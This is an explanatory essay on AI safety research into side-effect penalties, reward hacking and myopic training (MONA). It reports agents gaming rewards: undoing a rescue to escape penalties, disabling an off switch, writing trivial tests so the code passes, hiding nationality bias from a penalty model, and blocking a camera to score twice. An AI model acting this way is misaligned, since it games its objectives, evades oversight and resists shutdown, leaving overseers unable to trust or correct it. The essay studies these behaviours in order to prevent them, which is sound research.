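One reply to Bostrom is to limit the system's effort, either with a penalty like the 0.01 points or with a fixed cap on time and energy. This works if the penalty or cap covers everything the system uses. A robot that loses points for using its own battery, but not for sending ten other robots to inspect the office, has little reason to stop.

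Another reply is *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough, such as one with a 95% chance of success. A satisficing robot has no reason to do a seventh round. Bostrom answers that it has no reason to avoid one either, since a plan to inspect the office forever also meets the 95% threshold. The plan it carries out depends on how it searches for plans. Satisficing weakens the original worry by removing the extreme plan's advantage over the ordinary one, but it doesn't rule out the extreme plan.

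Jessica Taylor proposed a related method in 2016 called *quantilization*, in which a system picks at random from the best-scoring share of its possible actions. Suppose one plan in 10,000 locks out the staff, and all such plans score in the top tenth. A robot that picks from the top tenth then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking them out on each job, and a 63% chance of doing so at least once over 1,000 jobs. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) makes the same objection in general terms, that the system will still choose harmful actions some of the time.

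### Penalties for changing the world

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing every possible harm by penalising change itself. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward with such an *impact penalty* as

r − β·d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the current state, and s′ is the *baseline* state it is compared with. d measures the distance between the two states, and β sets the weight of the penalty. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. An agent crossing a room can walk around a vase with little delay, so the penalty should outweigh the time saved by knocking it over.

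The simplest baseline for a side-effect penalty is the state in which the agent started, but this can penalize the agent for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a small grid game, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal. The agent can reach the goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. But under two of the three kinds of penalty they tried, it showed excessive prevention by taking the dish off the belt, because eaten sushi is a permanent change from the starting state.

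A better baseline seems to be the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent loses nothing by letting it happen. With this baseline, the agents left the sushi alone.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline failed in another game, where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the designers want it to then leave the vase alone. Under most of the penalties with an inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

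If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as impact for as long as it stays unbroken. Suppose the penalty is q points per step, and putting the vase back takes k points of effort. Over a long run, putting it back pays when

γq/(1 − γ) > k

This is the value of permanent prevention with q in place of ph. With γ at 0.99, a penalty of 0.2 points per step makes bringing the problem back worth up to 19.8 points of effort. The agent keeps the 50 points for the rescue either way, so a larger reward would not help. In the experiment, the agent lost no points for moving, and even a very small penalty was enough to make it bring the problem back.

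Giving the reward only once stopped the cleaning robot from making new messes, but it doesn't help here because the agent breaks the vase to end a penalty, not to collect a second reward. In a 2021 interview with Alex Turner, Daniel Filan, the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, described a version of the same case in which a system cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

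Krakovna and colleagues scored each agent from 0, for breaking the vase, to 1, for the desired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with either of two penalties that used an inaction baseline scored 0, even with the best of the eight weights tried for each. One version avoided the problem by penalising only changes the agent could not reverse. Since the agent could always put the vase back, the rescue incurred no penalty and the agent gained nothing by undoing it.

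### Comparing one step at a time

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a baseline that removes the motive to break the vase. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing from the current state. It is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, when it earns its reward. After that, the vase stays safe if the agent does nothing, so leaving it alone incurs no further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this *stepwise baseline*, and none of their agents put the vase back.

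Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent is never penalized for it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, and compare the results.

Without such a simulation, the penalty can be far too small. Suppose an agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off switch, and the penalty measures how many future steps it will be able to run, discounted by γ. If it disables the switch at the first step, the penalty should be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 when γ is 0.996. But an agent that does nothing at the first step could still disable the switch at the second, so a one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1.

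Simulation doesn't solve every case. In an example from the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase. The simulation shows the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized at that point, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. It therefore has no reason to close the door. Turner added in the AXRP interview that closing the door could incur a second penalty, because saving the vase is also a change from what would happen by default.

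Under the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door but also puts the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, it does neither. Closing the door and returning the vase are both examples of *offsetting*, the researchers' term for an agent undoing an effect of its own action. People want the agent to close the door, because the danger to the vase was a by-product of going to the shop, but to leave the vase off the belt, because saving it was the purpose of the task.

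Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and building the task's purpose into the reward. The agent would be rewarded at every step on which the vase is whole, so the reward is for the problem's absence. It then leaves the vase safe as long as the reward per step is larger than the impact penalty per step. Similarly, a cleaning robot with an impact penalty has no reason to dirty the floor again if it loses more reward for each step the floor is dirty than it is penalized for a clean floor.

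Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that a reward large enough to protect the vase may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. It also gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, since the rewards continue after the task is done. And some tasks have no finished state to reward. Lindner and colleagues would prefer a baseline that forbids the agent from undoing the consequences of reaching its goal but lets it undo everything else. That requires a model of which events cause which, and they call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

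### When doing nothing is not safe

Both baselines treat doing nothing as a sensible standard, even when it would cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road would crash if the agent driving it stopped acting at any moment, so the agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

Ongoing prevention has a similar problem. If a fraud filter does nothing, fraudulent payments go through, so each payment it blocks counts as a change from the baseline and is penalized like an unwanted side effect. If the penalty is larger than the reward for stopping fraud, the filter scores higher by letting the fraud happen.

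The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it is bad. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system running the plant would choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. A stronger penalty would not make the system choose the oxygen, and a strong enough one would shut the plant down.

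### What the tests found

The earliest tests measured impact by whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state, so they treated one broken vase and a hundred as equally bad. *Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead measures how much harder each possible state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, then averages this over all states. In a game where the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, it pushed the box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of under the simpler measure, but under relative reachability it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved.

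Turner and colleagues used a broader measure called *attainable utility*. The designer supplies a set of other goals, which can be random. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could pursue that goal after taking an action a and after doing nothing (∅), and the penalty adds up the differences:

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ is the highest return the agent could get on goal i. The hope is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will also preserve its ability to pursue the right one, which nobody has managed to specify.

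They tested several versions in five small games. Every penalty they tried stopped the agent from wedging a crate in a corner and from bumping into a person, while an agent without a penalty did both. The other three games separated the versions:

| Penalty | Accepts shutdown | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Leaves a moving pallet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes |
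| The same, counting only losses of ability | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | Yes | Yes |

The agent without a penalty left both the rescued vase and the pallet alone, so the safeguards caused the failures in those columns. The full stepwise version passed every test, but only when the agent had a perfect model for simulating the future. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off switch.

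The strength of the penalty matters too. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, but it also ended the game. This made every other goal unattainable and so incurred the maximum penalty, λ. The agent still gained 0.33 by finishing when λ was 0.67, but it never finished when λ was above 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who gradually lowers the penalty's strength may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

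These games were tiny, but later ones were larger. In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells that live and die by simple rules. Measuring it with a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects with modest overhead. The same year, Krakovna and colleagues tested a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In their hardest game, using a neural network to estimate this reward cut the average number of side effects from 3 to about 1.

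Turner had become less hopeful by the time of the AXRP interview. Even if designers could set exactly how much impact a system may have, he expected competing companies to keep raising the limit. He also thought the main danger from a very capable system was that it would take power from people, and that a penalty designed to protect vases might not prevent this.

### Work in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has kept parts of these designs and changed what counts as impact. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects, so an agent should not be penalised for rescuing a vase. This may have a drawback, since counting only losses of ability let the agent in the 2019 tests disable its off switch.

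*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also counts only harm, which it defines as an outcome that is strictly worse for an individual than the one a specified alternative action would have produced. It measures how often harm occurs and how large the loss is. By this definition, saving a vase is not harm, and neither is blocking fraud, at least for the victim. But someone has to rank the outcomes, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

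If doing nothing is unsafe, the designer could compare the system with one that asks for help. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses a 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy in which an agent can hand any decision to a person, and the baseline is the expected performance of an agent that hands over every decision. Although this baseline is a standard for performance rather than impact, it would suit the motorway example better than a car with no one driving, provided the person can respond in time.

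*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, strengthening it during use after harmful outcomes and weakening it after safe ones.

Most other work on side effects in language-model agents measures them after training, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). One such test, *HarvestBench* (2026), gives an agent a task that never mentions harm to animals and measures whether it will spend extra fuel to avoid killing them. As with the robot that could lock the staff out, the harm lies outside the stated objective and the agent has to give something up to avoid it. The test doesn't measure whether an agent will undo a solution to escape a penalty, and the clearest evidence for that is still the vase on the conveyor belt.

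## Stopping later rewards from shaping how the problem is handled

The agent that put a vase back on a conveyor belt did so to avoid later penalties, and a robot that empties its bin onto the floor does so to earn a later reward. A designer could leave the rewards unchanged but change which ones count towards the earlier action during training. One method ignores later rewards that the action earns by influencing the problem. A more drastic method ignores all later rewards and has an overseer judge each step instead.

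### Drawing the incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use *causal influence diagrams* in *Agent Incentives* to work out what a system has a reason to influence. Each diagram shows a decision, the quantities the system tries to increase (its *utility*), and the other relevant parts of the situation, with arrows from causes to effects.

Suppose a cleaning robot decides in the morning whether to empty its bin onto the floor. The diagram contains this chain:

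morning decision → dirt in the afternoon → afternoon payment

Another arrow runs from the morning decision to the morning's reward, because emptying the bin costs the robot 2 points.

A system has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if its utility depends on how its decision influences that variable, apart from the decision's other effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the utility. The afternoon's dirt is on such a path. If the owner paid a fixed fee every afternoon, there would be no arrow from the dirt to the payment, and the robot would have no incentive to influence the dirt.

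The test shows that the robot may gain from controlling the dirt, but not whether it gains by keeping the floor dirty or by keeping it clean. With the earlier numbers (a reward of 10 for cleaning, a penalty of 1 for the work and γ at 0.9), emptying the bin gains the robot 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1 points. If the owner replaces the reward with a penalty of 7 for each dirty step, emptying the bin loses it 9.2 points. The arrows are the same in both cases, so a designer who removes the path removes any incentive to prevent dirt along with any incentive to make it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams also can't compare the strength of different incentives.

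Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, but they also affect the user's opinions, and a user with stronger opinions may be easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The system then earns nothing by changing those opinions, but it still earns reward by choosing posts the user already likes.

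### Scoring the robot as if dirt had arrived by default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. The designer marks part of the world as *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by influencing it deliberately. Training then scores an action a by the return

U(a, Z_ā)

where ā is a default action and Z_ā is the delicate part of the world as it would have developed after that default. The action keeps its real effects on everything else.

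In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. If the person's position is treated as delicate and the default is that they stay where they are, the agent plans as if pushing them would leave the path blocked, so it goes the long way. It will still take the short way if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path.

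For the cleaning robot, the owner should mark the arrival of new dirt as delicate. If the owner marked all the dirt on the floor as delicate, cleaning would change nothing in the calculation and would earn no reward. When the arrival of dirt is the delicate part and the default is to leave the bin alone, emptying the bin loses 2 points and adds no dirt in the calculation, so the robot gets no credit for cleaning up the spill later. Emptying the bin therefore always scores 2 points less than waiting, however large the reward for cleaning is and however far ahead the robot plans.

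If the bin tips over by accident, the floor is already dirty when the robot makes its next decision, and cleaning it earns the usual net 9 points. A simpler rule that never rewarded the robot for cleaning up dirt from its own bin would give it no reason to clean up after such accidents.

When the robot was rewarded for each cleaning, removing a doormat was worth up to 6.3 points. With a path-specific score, removing the mat earns nothing, because the calculation leaves out the effect on how much dirt arrives. But laying a mat earns nothing either, so the robot will not lay one if doing so takes even a small effort.

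A robot with a path-specific score may also lose its reason to avoid spills. Suppose the owner deducts 12 points for each dirty step and still gives 10 for cleaning. A spill then loses the robot 0.9 × (12 + 1 − 10) = 2.7 points, so carrying the bin in a way that makes a spill 10 percentage points less likely gains it 0.27 points on average. An ordinary robot will carry the bin that way even if doing so loses it 0.1 points, but one with a path-specific score won't, because its calculation leaves out the spill.

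Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to influence it is unlikely to do much harm by accident. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. The method therefore suits problems that a system would have to create deliberately. An open bin full of dust is less stable, so a robot that is careless with its bin needs some other incentive to be careful.

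The designer also has to estimate what would have happened by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes, or assuming that it stays the same. In the office, the owner could simulate a robot that never touches its bin, assume a 20% chance of new dirt at each step, or assume that no new dirt arrives. Experiments alone can't supply the answer, except for effects within a single time step, because the score combines the effects of one action with the dirt that would have followed another, and no one can observe both in the same real office. The designer therefore needs a simulator or further assumptions, as well as a correct diagram of what affects what.

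### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that doesn't require the designer to know which later rewards are suspect. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each step on

r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later steps. The system looks no further than the present step, as if γ were 0, and any planning has to come from the overseer. The overseer must judge the action without seeing what it leads to.

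Emptying the bin earns −2 points plus whatever approval the overseer gives it, while the net 9 points for sweeping up afterwards count only towards the sweeping. SCoRe separated rewards in the same way, so that its bonus for correcting a mistake didn't reward a wrong first answer. Similarly, a rented robot gains nothing by leaving an office dirty to prolong its rental, because its later earnings don't count towards the present step.

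Lowering γ discourages useful work, such as moving a heavy cupboard, as well as emptying the bin. Approval avoids this drawback because an overseer can tell the two apart. If moving the cupboard gets 5 points of approval and emptying the bin gets none, the robot moves the cupboard and leaves the bin alone. The overseer can also approve of laying a doormat, which a path-specific score gives the robot no reason to do.

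Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that the method removes the system's incentive to influence later states or rewards. Only the present reward and the approval count as utility for the present decision, so no path leads from the decision through a later state to its utility. The system still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by making a useless action look useful.

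### When approval lets the problem back in

If waiting gets no approval, the robot will empty its bin whenever doing so gets more than 2 points of approval. An overseer could mistakenly give that much after hearing that the robot needs to sort the dirt on the floor. A subtler mistake would be to base approval on a correct forecast of the robot's earnings, which would favour the spill.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. Applied to the bin, they work out as follows:

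| What approval depends on | When emptying the bin gets approval |
|---|---|
| Whether the action would help the overseer finish the job in their own way | If the overseer wrongly thinks that dirt on the floor would help them |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be to the robot | If the overseer wrongly thinks that it is useful |
| A prediction from a market or a research team | If the forecasters expect a later payment and don't mention the mess |
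| The reward the overseer earns by finishing the job, perhaps in a simulator | If the overseer sweeps up the dirt and earns the payment without noticing where it came from |
| The reward the robot earns by finishing the job in a simulator | If the simulator pays for cleaning up spilled dirt |
| The reward the robot really earns later | Whenever the trick pays under ordinary training |

The prediction market shows how expertise can make approval worse. Traders who bet on the robot's future payments have an incentive to notice that a dirty floor will raise those payments, but none to say that the owner wouldn't want this. The overseer sees a high price and approves without learning about the bin.

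MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. If the robot pushes dust under a carpet and the overseer mistakes this for cleaning, the robot earns approval at once. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect single-step tricks more easily than multi-step plans, provided the steps are small enough to judge.

### Three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where an early action could set up an unearned reward later. In the main language-model tests, both methods received the same rewards at each step, but ordinary reinforcement learning also credited early actions with later rewards.

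In the programming environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, but no extra reward for covering the problem well. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had learned to set itself an easier problem. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's program called the standard sorting function. Over ten training runs with each method, MONA models earned less measured reward but did better on tests they hadn't written.

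In the loan environment, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only its summary to accept or reject the loan. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had constructed the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the most a model could earn on average without using nationality was

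0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.4

MONA models earned about this much reward. Ordinary models earned more, even though the average penalty for mentioning nationality was below 0.002 under both methods. The ordinary models had learned to describe the same finances in more worrying terms when the applicant was English, and then to reject applications that sounded worrying. When the researchers switched only the nationality on each application, the ordinary models' reward fell sharply, while the MONA models' reward hardly changed.

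The researchers also used this environment to test approval that depends on outcomes. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of a model, let it make the loan decision, and used the resulting reward as approval. The trained model learned to sway the frozen one through the tone of its summaries, so nationality affected the decisions again. MONA had stopped the model from cooperating with its own later steps, but this form of approval rewarded it for influencing another model's decisions.

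The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to a case of an agent prolonging a problem for reward. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes has up to 50 steps to push a box into a hole. It earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box, which keeps the task open, and then push both boxes into the hole.

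Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that the original team released for agents with neural networks:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Delivers one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

The approval here came from calculating the best policy under the reward the designers intended, which few designers can do. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. The agent unlearned this behavior, so MONA can remove the trick as well as keep agents from discovering it.

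None of the three environments lets a system recreate a problem it has solved. They do test for early actions that are worth taking only because of a later reward, which such a strategy requires. The language-model tasks had only two steps, so the evidence for longer plans comes from the small grid.

### The cost in performance

A system trained with MONA will usually earn less reward than one trained on the whole task. In the tests, much of that lost reward would have come from tricks the designers didn't want. But the overseer also won't approve a good strategy that they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. An overseer would probably have discouraged the move, because even leading players first thought it was a mistake and only later recognised it as brilliant.

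The loss depends on the overseer. If approval equals the return a human expert would get by taking over after the action, MONA earns at least as much measured reward as the expert. If it equals the best return anyone could get, MONA finds the best policy. Like the guarantee for potential-based rewards, these theorems provide little assurance when the reward itself is wrong.

Designers can also let the system look a few steps ahead. In Camera Dropbox, this helped agents finish the task when the approval was inaccurate, but agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Agents could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera required more boxes, and therefore more steps, but a designer who doesn't know of a trick can't know how many steps it takes.

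In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't follow. They did not recommend it for the systems that existed then, because they thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

Heath, an independent researcher, tested whether a learned model could replace the exact approval in Camera Dropbox. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour of delivering one box, and another to predict whether it would lead to the trick of blocking the camera and delivering two. He used the difference between the predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. The absence of the trick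 is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom delivers even one box has had little chance to learn the trick.

### Selection among short-sighted systems

Even if training judges each step separately, developers may compare several trained systems and keep the ones with the best results. That selection can bring back the incentive that this training removed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this in very small tests in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*.

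In one of them, an agent repeatedly plays a game against its own previous action. It can cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on both choices:

| Previous action | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. But the researchers trained the agents with γ set to 0, so an agent should ignore the next reward and defect. Cooperation stands for any sacrifice that makes later tasks more rewarding, such as spilling dirt to clean it up.

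Agents trained in the ordinary way almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many of the agents then learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate raised their own later rewards, so they were less likely to be replaced, although nothing in their individual training favoured cooperation.

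The effect was stronger in large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent, and when selection happened often, which gave individual training less time to undo it. The same pattern appeared in a prediction task. The best guess for each of two random numbers was 0, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict next time. With selection, agents learned to guess above 0.5 for the first number, even though that made the guess worse.

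A company that leases cleaning robots could make the same mistake. Suppose it trains each robot with γ at 0, so that training counts the 2 points lost by emptying the bin but not the rewards for cleaning up afterwards. Every month, though, it replaces the lowest-scoring robots with copies of the highest-scoring ones. In an office with no other dirt, robots that repeatedly empty their bins and clean up the mess score highest, so if a few start doing this by chance, the monthly selection favours them. The behaviour spreads if selection favours it more strongly than each robot's own training discourages it.

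Short-sighted training can also fail without selection. Krueger and colleagues trained single agents with Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience. With γ at 0, three of five agents still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agents couldn't see their previous action and usually repeated it. An agent that cooperated had therefore usually cooperated the time before and earned about 0, while one that defected had usually defected before and earned about −0.5. The agents credited their current action with a reward that their previous action had made possible. An agent that can see its situation should be less prone to this error.

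Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each agent to a different copy of the environment after every step. A robot that spills dirt in one office then loses 2 points, and the next robot to arrive earns the reward for cleaning it up. The spiller no longer has an advantage when the company compares the two. In small tests, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without selection, though ten agents with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy also depends on what the company compares. If it tests one version of the robot in one group of offices and another version elsewhere, robots of the same version will benefit from one another's spills.

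Context swapping did not work well in a larger simulation of a news service. The simulated users became more interested in the topics the system showed them and returned more often if they liked the articles. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their users more than equally accurate systems that weren't.

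Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later repeated this simulation and found that context swapping slowed the change in users' interests at first but eventually increased it. They then kept selecting among systems, but scored each one by the clicks it would have received if its recommendations hadn't altered users' interests. Across 100 runs, this changed users' interests less than ordinary selection did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Interests still shifted somewhat, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.
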